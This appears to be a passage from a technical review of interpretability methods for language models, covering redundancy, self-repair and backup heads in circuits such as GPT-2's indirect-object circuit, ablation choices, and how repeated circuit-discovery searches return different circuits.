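The drop from 0.74 to 0.59 also doesn't show that redundancy deepens. Suppose each feature has an effect of 1 and each pair has an effect of 1.48, all in the same direction. With no three-way interaction, removing all three would have an effect of 3 × 1.48 − 3 × 1 = 1.44, which is 0.48 of the sum of their individual effects. The observed 0.59 is higher, so in this simplified case the three-way interaction would partly offset the pairwise ones. The experiment covered only eight sets of three, and it measured changes in internal features, so it doesn't show whether the ablations impair Geneformer's performance.

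*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, also calls components redundant when ablating them together has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, and it calls them coupled when the joint effect is larger. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect of ablating a group of attention heads and a group of MLP neurons was 24% smaller than the sum. By this convention, the name-movers and their backups would be coupled.

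Counting changed answers can also make small additive effects look like redundancy. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models on questions about images that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when 21 heads were removed together didn't change when any one of them was removed alone. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. The paper treats this share as a rate of redundancy, but it also found that removing single heads lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Many small contributions that add up would give the same result, even if no head compensated for another.

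KL divergence can make additive effects look more than additive. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads each move the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, removing both produces about four times the divergence of removing one, or twice the sum of their separate effects. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used KL divergence to study ten heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum of the separate effects for one form of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. *Gotta Catch them all* attributes the higher ratios to dependence between heads, but the metric alone could produce them.

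### The sign of an interaction in practice

One circuit can contain both positive and negative interactions. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the early MLP layers that support this behaviour, alone and in pairs. Most pairs had negative interactions, as they would in a simple chain, where removing an early layer takes away part of the later layers' input. But layer 2 had positive interactions with layers 1 and 3. Ablating layer 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each layer seems to partly compensate for the loss of the other.

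A positive interaction doesn't always mean that one component can do another's job. Suppose a name-mover adds 2 to the logit difference, and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1.5:

| Removed | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 |
| Name-mover | 0 | 0.5 |
| Counterweight | 2 | −1.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

The interaction is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = +1.5, although the model has no spare name-mover. The sign of the single effect helps to distinguish the two cases, because removing a counterweight alone improves the answer, while removing a dormant backup alone doesn't change it.

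*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) estimated interactions between the name-movers, the backups and the negative name-movers in the IOI circuit by ablating many combinations of heads. Per pair of heads, the name-movers interacted with the negative name-movers 6.8 times as strongly as with the backups under mean ablation, and 5.3 times as strongly under zero ablation. The three groups also had a three-way interaction that the pairwise ones couldn't explain. These results are averages over groups, so they don't identify which individual heads interact.

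Khemais zeroed an attention head and an MLP layer, separately and together, in three examples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In an IOI example, the interaction was 12% as large as the summed single effects. A search for a simple rule that would predict the interaction's sign in all three examples found none.

Interactions between important neurons may also vary too much to be useful for correcting single-neuron estimates. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested 184 pairs of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The total interaction on each prompt correlated only weakly with the shortfall in the single-neuron estimates (0.20 and 0.18, respectively), so the paper kept its additive ranking as a first approximation. Like Yavuz, it tested neurons that ranked highly on their own, so the result provides little evidence about dormant backups.

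### The cost of searching combinations

A blind search for the name-movers and their eight backups would have to find one set of eleven heads among about 10¹⁶ possible sets. Kendiukhov took 6.5 hours on a laptop to test eight sets of three features. At that rate, testing every set of three among the 4,065 features traced in one Geneformer layer would take about a million years.

Researchers reduce the computation needed by deciding in advance which ablations to run. For IOI, CoAx takes half as many runs as measuring each candidate's interaction with each name-mover separately, which gives a slightly lower ROC-AUC, 0.927. Chen and colleagues avoid searching combinations by running both noising and denoising, which takes roughly twice the computation of an ordinary circuit search. *Mechanistic Tomography* samples combinations, with extra weight on those that remove at least two name-movers,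 because the backups' role is easiest to see once the main path is weak.

Each shortcut leaves some redundancy undetected. CoAx can miss it when the analyst has no suitable primary set, or when enough copies remain outside the set to compensate for each other's removal. Noising and denoising can both miss a component in a group of three where any two are enough. Sampling detects redundancy only in the combinations that researchers happen to test.

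Gong and colleagues tested CoAx mainly on attention heads, with only a brief check on groups of MLP neurons. Yavuz changed neurons only at the last token of the question. Neither experiment would reveal a backup that works through MLP neurons at an earlier token.

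## Whether self-repair is a backup switching on or an effect of how the component was removed

Most of the experiments so far compare a model with a component in place to the same model without it. When a second component contributes more after the removal, a backup may have switched on, or the ablation may only have removed an opposition that was already there and was proportional to the signal. Comparing two states can't show which explanation is right, because a straight line and a sudden switch can both pass through any two points. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues therefore tested the second explanation, which they had proposed, by weakening the signal in steps.

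### Every replacement value as a dose

The method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail that decides the answer, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let a be a component's value on one prompt and a′ its value on the partner prompt. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Any replacement value v then has a position λ, the dose, defined by

v = m − (λ/2)Δ.

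At λ = 1 the formula gives a, the component's normal value. At λ = −1 it gives a′, the opposite signal. At λ = 0 it gives the midpoint, which carries no information about which of the two prompts the model is reading. Solving for the dose gives

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3, and for the true statement Δ is −4. Zero ablation sets v to 0, so the dose is 2 × (3 − 0)/(−4) = −1.5, which is more than a full reversal of the neuron's signal. For the false statement Δ is +4 and the dose is +1.5, so zero ablation strengthens the neuron's normal signal.

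| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 or 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Mean of equally many true and false statements | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from a true statement | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample from a false statement | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Mean ablation looks neutral here only because this pair's midpoint equals the overall mean. For a pair with values of 3.5 and 3.1, the same replacement value of 3 gives a dose of −1.5 on the first prompt, because the formula divides by a small contrast. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. Resampling from a balanced set either leaves the signal alone or reverses it, with equal probability. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent noise in self-repair comes from these uncontrolled doses.

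The problem also affects the IOI circuit. On this scale, mean ablation of two name-mover heads in GPT-2 small had a median dose close to 0 for both heads, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

### A true-or-false task in four models

In the main experiment, Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, to judge whether statements were true. They started with 1,208 known facts and made a false partner for each by swapping in another answer of the same kind. For each model, they kept the pairs it judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598. They measured the margin, the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one.

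In each model, much of this verdict depends on one or two core neurons. Replacing their values with those from the partner prompt removed 53% to 57% of the margin. The researchers then tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons, whose output weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "false" or "fake". At each dose, they replaced a later component's value with its value on the partner prompt at the same dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. A component supports the right verdict if the result is positive and opposes it if the result is negative.

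They describe each component's contribution with a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

The term "own" is the component's contribution when the core's signal is neutral, and γ is the slope of that contribution against the core's signal. If γ is positive, the component relays the core's signal. If γ is negative, the contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and the component is called a counterweight.

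A neuron in layer 27 of the Qwen model shows how this can imitate self-repair. On true statements, its fitted line has an own term of −1.78 and a slope of −1.16, so it lowers the margin by 2.94 logits in the undamaged model and by 1.78 when the core's signal is neutral. Removing the signal therefore makes the neuron lower the margin by 1.16 logits less, but it still pushes against the right verdict and has not taken over another component's work. It began to push toward the right verdict only when the researchers pushed the core well past full reversal.

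Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, though the test did not check whether the response was linear. Fifty-two of these were counterweights and 16 were relays, a ratio that applies only to components chosen for their vocabulary. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The same kind of response appeared in the models' base versions, so instruction tuning didn't create it. Normalisation explained little of the response.

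### A straight line or a threshold

A backup that switches on only after the main signal has failed should have a threshold. The table compares a counterweight with a backup that starts to respond when the dose falls below +0.5.

| Dose | Contribution of a counterweight | Contribution of a backup with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
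| −1 | 1 | 3 |

An ablation that compares only +1 with 0 shows a rise of 1 for both the counterweight and the backup. The half dose distinguishes them because it changes only the counterweight.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then took new measurements at +0.5 and −0.5. The median error at these new doses was 9% of each component's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence against a threshold than it seems, because a line fitted to the backup in the table at the same three doses would explain about 83% of the variance at the half doses.

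A better test is whether a curve fits much more closely than a line. In the real models, adding a quadratic term typically removed only 3% to 9% of the error left by the line, but it would remove about 71% for the backup in the table. That counts against a threshold of this kind in most of the components.

However, the response isn't perfectly straight. A quadratic curve and simple interpolation between neighbouring doses both predicted the half doses better than the lines did. This may be partly because they could fit true and false statements separately, whereas the lines for the two classes share a slope. The researchers conclude that the response is smooth and nearly linear between −1 and +1, but don't claim to have ruled out every other smooth curve. The response levels off beyond full reversal.

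A component can also contain a threshold even when its contribution changes in a straight line with the dose, because each measurement compares two prompts whose doses mirror each other. For example, the core neuron has values of 5 and 1 at full signal, and a later neuron might output whatever part of the core's value exceeds 3. The later neuron's outputs on the two prompts would then be 2 and 0 at full signal, 1 and 0 at half signal, 0 and 0 at the neutral dose, and 0 and 2 at full reversal. The difference between the outputs falls in a straight line from 2 to −2, despite the threshold.

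Averaging can have the same effect. If a backup switches on suddenly at a different dose on each prompt, and those doses are spread evenly, its average contribution rises in a straight line. Ruling this out would require response curves for individual prompts.

One result doesn't fit a purely linear system, in which separate effects would add exactly. Reversing both of the Mistral model's two core neurons moved the opposing components by more than the sum of the shifts from reversing each alone. The two core neurons in the Gemma model showed no such excess at the same dose.

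### What the weights can predict

If the opposition exists before any ablation, there should be some sign of it in the model's weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction a core neuron writes to the residual stream with the directions each later component reads. They scored this alignment against 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Better-aligned components had steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

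This is evidence that the slope reflects a connection in the trained network rather than something the ablation created. But the score can't predict whether a component opposes the core or relays its signal. It also correlates about as well with a component's contribution in the undamaged model, so it may identify components that matter to the verdict in general.

### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

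Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on IOI, using pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged. They varied the output of the two name-movers in layer 9. Ten heads from the known circuit are in later layers and could respond. Seven of them responded roughly linearly with a reliable slope, and all seven slopes were negative. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. None of the ten heads tested in earlier layers, which the change can't reach, had a reliable slope.

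Two of the three remaining heads barely responded. The third, the other negative name-mover, responded along a curve, and a straight line explained only 41% of the variance in its response. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the name-movers, a straight line explained 97%. A curved response can therefore come from another component in between, and isn't by itself evidence that a backup switched on.

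Five of the seven are heads that the researchers classify as backup name-movers. They could still be backups rather than counterweights, because a negative slope doesn't show that a head opposed the answer before the signal disappeared. The slope is the same whether a head's contribution goes from −1 to 0 (it stops opposing the answer), from 0 to +1 (a dormant backup), or from +0.5 to +1.5 (a partial backup that was already helping).

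The true-or-false results contain examples of the last two. One neuron in the Mistral model has an own term of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so its fitted contribution is almost exactly 0 in the undamaged model and +0.095 when the core's signal is neutral. It behaves like a dormant backup even though its response is fairly linear. A direction within one of the same model's attention heads already supports the verdict in the undamaged model, and its contribution rises from about +0.22 to +0.30 when the core's signal is gone.

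How the backups respond to ablation is therefore a separate question from what they contribute before it. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight documented IOI backups already added 0.57 to the logit difference with the name-movers still in place, so as a group they were active and supporting the answer. If a group only opposed the answer, losing that opposition could raise its contribution to zero at most, so "counterweight" in that sense describes these heads poorly. "Dormant" is also too strong, although some individual heads may be closer to dormant than the group is.

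Under both explanations, later components contribute differently after the removal, and the change depends on what the ablated component was writing. The explanations differ on what the later components were doing before the removal. Gong and colleagues describe backups that an ablation activates, while Ahmad and colleagues describe a connection that was already active before the ablation. Some evidence favours the second description even for heads that help the answer. McDougall and colleagues had already found that the name-movers' output makes the backups attend less to "Mary" in the undamaged model. The slopes of the ten later heads also correlated (0.82) with how well the name-movers' output aligned with the later heads' query weights, which help determine where a head attends. Alignment with the later heads' key and value weights showed no such correlation.

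The backups' response also grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the three name-movers. This fits a gradual response better than a single all-or-nothing switch, but three steps are too few to show the shape of the curve, and the name-movers aren't equal in strength.

The most likely explanation involves both a counterweight and backups. Head 10.7 is a counterweight because it opposes the right name, "Mary", even before the name-movers are removed. The backup heads already give "Mary" some support, but the name-movers' output limits it. As that output fades, their support grows, so they can act as backups without a separate mechanism to switch them on.

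Researchers could test this directly by lowering the name-movers' signal from +1 to 0 in many small steps and recording each backup head's own contribution on each prompt. A flat stretch followed by a rise would indicate a threshold, while a rise from the first step would indicate a connection that was already active. The value at +1 would show whether the head's initial effect on the answer was negative, zero or positive.

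The existing dose results are too narrow to settle the question for language models in general. They come mainly from one task, at the single token where the model outputs its verdict, and from components that the researchers chose because their vocabulary was easy to read. Other components may behave differently. The IOI count is also somewhat fragile. When the researchers left out the measurements from the undamaged model, two of the later heads no longer passed the test, and one head that the change can't reach passed it. They say their results don't rule out a component that has almost no connection to the core in the undamaged model and activates only after an ablation.

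### When zeroing and resampling disagree

The choice of replacement value can also determine whether a component seems to matter. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Zeroing 12 selected MLP neurons lowered the model's margin for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

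But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, or with their average over other questions, the margin changed by 1% or less, because the neurons barely vary. Their values were typically about 2.5 in size and differed by only 0.12 from each neuron's average on the other questions. Later layers rely on this nearly constant input, but it doesn't indicate which city is right.

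The neurons therefore look important under zero ablation but irrelevant under resample ablation, so comparing one model's zero ablations with another's resample ablations could make two identical implementations look different.

Setting a neuron to 0 is an extreme change on the dose scale. If the neuron's values on two questions are 2.6 and 2.4, setting it to 0 gives a dose of −25 on the first question, far outside the range of the straight-line results. The scale measures only what differs between paired prompts, so it poorly describes the loss of something they share.

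The methods sometimes agree. For the two-step questions, such as the one about *The Lion King*, Yavuz also chose a group of neurons by zero ablation. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing them lowered the margin by a median of 131%, enough to make the wrong answer score higher, and replacing their values with those from a different question lowered it by 137%. These neurons carry something that changes between questions. A control with random neurons would not have revealed this difference between the two groups, because ablating either group did far more damage than ablating random neurons.

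### Choosing the least damaging replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, begin by asking how well the model could have performed without the component. They distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output does damage. Deletion removes information that the rest of the model needed, while spoofing inserts misleading information or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Replacing a name-mover's output with its output on the sentence about Gary and Nora does both, since it removes "Mary" and adds a signal for a name that isn't in the original sentence.

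Optimal ablation keeps the deletion and reduces the spoofing as far as possible. It replaces the component's output with a single constant, the same for every prompt, chosen so that the ablated model stays as close as possible to the original:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(model with the component fixed at a, original model).

There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

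They prove that no other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less average damage than the optimal constant. A random replacement chooses among constants, so its average damage is the average of theirs. If one constant causes a loss of 0.2 and another causes 0.6, choosing between them with equal probability causes 0.4 on average, while always using the first causes 0.2. Since zero, mean and resample ablation all ignore the prompt, any damage they do beyond the optimal amount comes from the replacement value, not from the missing information.

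On IOI in GPT-2 small, that excess made up most of the damage the usual methods measured. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Its ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking from counterfactual prompts, which keep the sentence and change only the names. The rank correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

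Optimal ablation therefore corrects one kind of false critical-path result, in which a component seems essential only because the value that replaced it disrupted everything downstream. Replacing the capital-city neurons' activations with their mean already did almost no damage, so replacing them with the best constant should do almost none either.

Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of self-repair. Later components can still respond to the constant, and the search tends to choose a value that helps them compensate, such as the head output at which a backup works best. An unbalanced set of prompts can also skew the choice of constant. If nine statements in ten are true, the best constant may be the value that signals "true", which leaves the component's normal signal almost intact on most prompts.

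A small effect under optimal ablation is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't need the component's information on those prompts, but finding a backup still requires a joint ablation. Each joint ablation needs a new search for constants, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are ablated.

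## How redundancy makes circuit discovery return different circuits

Automated circuit searches rely on ablation, so redundancy affects them too. In the OR network, ACDC kept only one branch, and the order of testing determined which one. In a language model, that order may be as arbitrary as the numbering of the attention heads, so two runs on the same model can return different circuits that look like evidence of two mechanisms.

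### Pruning two parallel branches

Suppose a signal can reach the output by two routes, input → A₁ → A₂ → output and input → B₁ → B₂ → output, and the output is 1 if either route delivers the signal. ACDC works backwards from the output, corrupting each connection in turn and leaving it corrupt if that raises the error by less than a threshold. The table shows the output after each test in two runs that differ only in which branch ACDC tests first.

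| Connection tested | Run that tests A first | Run that tests B first |
|---|---|---|
| A₂ → output | 1, so remove | 0, so keep |
| B₂ → output | 0, so keep | 1, so remove |
| A₁ → A₂ | 1, so remove | 0, so keep |
| B₁ → B₂ | 0, so keep | 1, so remove |
| Input → A₁ | 1, so remove | 0, so keep |
| Input → B₁ | 0, so keep | 1, so remove |

The first test determines which circuit the search returns. Once the search has removed A₂ → output, nothing earlier in branch A can affect the output, so the search removes the rest of that branch too. Each run returns a circuit of three connections that reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and the two circuits share no connections.

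A small change in the prompts can have the same effect as a change of order. Suppose the output is the larger of the two branches' signals, the threshold is 0.05, and the search always tests A first. If A delivers 1 and B delivers 0.96, removing A lowers the output by 0.04, so the search drops A and keeps B. If B delivers 0.94 on other prompts, removing A lowers the output by 0.06, so the search keeps A and drops B.

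The number of circuits that reproduce a network's output exactly grows quickly with the number of redundant copies. In the OR network, A alone, B alone and the pair all work, while in the ADDER and AND networks only the pair does. With ten interchangeable components, any non-empty subset would work, which gives 1,023 circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted valid explanations in networks trained on logical functions and small enough to list every candidate. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't produce a unique explanation either, because several algorithms fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size.

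### How much repeated searches differ

Chen and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small by running three search methods with 30 random seeds each. For each pair of runs, they counted the connections that appeared in only one of the two circuits. They repeated the count for searches that combine noising with denoising, which should find both branches of an OR gate. The table shows how many more differences noising alone produced on IOI.

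| Search method | How it chooses connections | Extra differences, 100-connection circuits | 1,000 connections | 5,000 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes them one at a time | 3.4 | 21.8 | 127 |
| Edge Pruning | Learns an on/off switch for each, all together | 8.4 | 89.6 | 510 |
| Edge attribution patching | Ranks them by a gradient estimate | 0.6 | 4.7 | 14.5 |

Attribution patching varies least between runs, but it can miss the same components every time. Both members of an OR gate get gradient scores close to zero, so every run leaves both out.

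The extra variation is modest for ACDC. Swapping one connection for another counts as two differences, so 127 differences are about 64 swaps in a circuit of 5,000 connections. OR gates may not explain all of the variation. For Edge Pruning, the combined search averages two separately learned sets of switches, which would make the result more consistent even in a model without OR gates.

Shuffling the search order produces larger differences. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer of GPT-2, keeping the threshold fixed. The IOI circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the average rose to 2,195, but only 302 appeared in all runs. Attribution patching has no search order, yet it returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

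### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Different circuits could reflect different mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that differ in structure also differ in function. In their main task, a model reads five words, then a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training text, and added a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

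In the table, overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. To measure transfer, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that looked specific to one band. Transfer is the resulting gain in accuracy on the other conditions divided by the gain on that band.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer | Circuit accuracy retained by the connections common to all five conditions |
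|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% | 14% |

Two searches on the same band returned circuits that differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. Yet the circuits were interchangeable, in that a circuit from one run was as accurate on another run's data as on its own, to within about 2%. This held even in Pythia 1.4B, where only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs.

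The last column understates how much of the mechanism the larger models have in common across conditions, because it counts only connections that appear in all five. Connections found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M parameters. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits again differed in structure but mostly worked across bands.

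Near-ties in the search explain much of the disagreement. A separate gradient method ranked 59% to 84% of the band-specific connections below the cut-off for a circuit of the same size. ACDC had included connections that were barely worth keeping, and a slightly different set of words could change which ones it included.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues applied them to models with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which a cue at the start of the prompt determines which of two rules applies, copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLP layers damaged only the memorised answers. In these six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different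 rules overlapped by 0.21 and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a clear split between mechanisms, though a split between attention and MLP layers is probably easier to detect than two similar routes through the same heads.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible explanations for the different circuits: the search is unstable, several minimal circuits are equally valid, or the model itself has several independent routes. Their results support the first two but are only compatible with the third, so they don't show that the Pythia models are redundant. Removing any one of the 75 circuits from its model reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, so no other complete route was left. Any redundancy must lie in the parts where the circuits differ.

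### Two circuits that each work alone

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* deliberately looks for alternative circuits by finding one, then searching again with a penalty for reusing its connections. For IOI, it found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that share only 96. Each ranks the right name first on every prompt when all other connections are set to zero. The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. In 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared every time.

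A circuit that can perform the task by itself may still be unable to take over when another circuit is removed. The second circuit scores 100% by itself, but when the researchers removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. This happened even though more than 90% of the second circuit was still in place. Either the shared connections are vital, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit once the first is gone. The search also favours this outcome, because its objective rewards circuits whose removal breaks the behaviour.

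Many circuits can also exist simply because connections' contributions add up, which could be the case for Yavuz's separate groups of neurons that each flip an answer. If 12 connections contribute equally and any four, but no fewer, give the right answer, there are 495 minimal circuits even if the connections don't interact. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* offers a similar explanation. A large model has so many possible subsets that many add up to nearly the same result, and the answer doesn't change as long as the difference stays within the margin.

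The smallest circuit in the paper has three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. By itself, it picks the right name on 86.7% of prompts. This is surprising because head 10.7, a negative name-mover, normally lowers the score of "Mary". In this circuit, the head probably spreads its attention evenly because it receives nothing to guide it, and so it suppresses every word. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the score of "John" falls further. If so, the circuit solves the task in a way that the intact model doesn't, and its success alone is weak evidence of how GPT-2 normally finds the answer.

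Cutting any one of the three connections in the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or above, while cutting any two lowers it to about 31%. This matches the earlier network that needs any two of its three components. But the three connections form a chain, which a single cut should disable, so the second cut must lower accuracy through other routes. An accuracy of 31% is well below chance, so the damaged model usually picks the wrong name.

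The three connections are harder to replace as a group. When the researchers banned all three, their search found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the whole task, but it did find sparse, accurate circuits when they split the prompts by which name comes first. An ordinary search cannot discover such a split because, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out, the standard procedure averages over all examples and returns one circuit, without checking whether the model processes the examples in the same way.

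### Evidence for a stable core

Circuits look more consistent when researchers compare whole components instead of connections. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, took the top 10% of attention heads and MLP layers for each of 1,000 prompts, on six tasks in five models. They kept the components that appeared for at least half of a task's prompts. With a gradient-based method, these made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. On most tasks, removing them did more damage than removing the same number and type of randomly chosen components.

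This is good evidence that models rely on some of the same components from prompt to prompt, but those components may not be specific to the task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. Many of the shared components are MLP layers that seem necessary for almost any task. Recurring individual neurons were more task-specific. They made up only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit, but removing them hurt performance on their own task far more than on other tasks.

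The strongest evidence against a hidden backup comes from *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026), in which researchers removed a circuit and searched again. They studied how four models choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, a person should come after "The victim was examined by the", while a thing is more likely after "The victim was blinded by the". They ranked connections by integrated gradients, and three searches on different samples produced circuits that overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0.

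They then removed the 20 highest-ranked connections and searched the rest of the model for a replacement. In the table, 1 means normal performance and 0 means performance on the corrupt prompt.

| Model | Top 20 removed | Most damaging other set of 20 removed | Best new circuit without the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
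| Qwen 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

After they removed the whole circuit instead, no new circuit scored above 0.0005. So on this task, the top 20 connections are critical as a group, and the model has no compact replacement for them. But the second search adds little to the ablation. With the top 20 gone, the whole remaining model scored almost nothing, so a circuit inside it could succeed only by leaving out connections that interfere. The search in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for such circuits, but the search used here only ranks connections.

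The result is also consistent with redundancy inside the removed set. Integrated gradients gives a score to both branches of an OR gate, so the first circuit may already have contained both the main components and their backups. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and if several parallel branches start there, cutting it would disable them all. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't rule out a backup spread over many connections.

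### Comparing circuits from two models

A difference between two models' circuits is informative only if it exceeds the difference between repeated searches on one model. In Pythia 1.4B, two runs on the same kind of data overlapped by 0.39, so an overlap of 0.37 between two models would not be evidence of separate mechanisms. The comparison must also use the same search method for both models. Li and Subramani found that the circuits two methods returned for one task overlapped less (0.23) than the circuits a single method returned for two different tasks (0.56).

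Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, keeping the connections that most of them select, and testing each circuit under the other's conditions. The last test works for two versions of one model, such as before and after further training, because their connections correspond. For models trained from different random seeds, researchers would first have to match the heads by role.

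A search can also misleadingly return the same circuit for models that differ in redundancy. Suppose one model has two branches, A and B, that can each produce the behaviour, and another has only B. A search that tests A first will return B for both models, with a perfect score each time. Removing only B destroys the behaviour in the second model but has no effect in the first. A search that also uses denoising would find A in the first model.

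Loose scoring can also hide differences between circuits. When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection from each of its components, even those the search rejected. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points. Two different circuits can therefore both look complete because the scoring restores connections that the searches left out.

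Researchers need ablation to find out whether the models differ in redundancy. They can take the groups of connections that some runs select and others don't, remove each group separately from the full model, and then remove the groups together. If each separate removal barely reduces the logit difference, but the joint removal reduces it by much more than the sum of the separate reductions, the groups can compensate for each other's loss. If the joint removal also has little effect, the runs probably differed only in connections that hardly matter.
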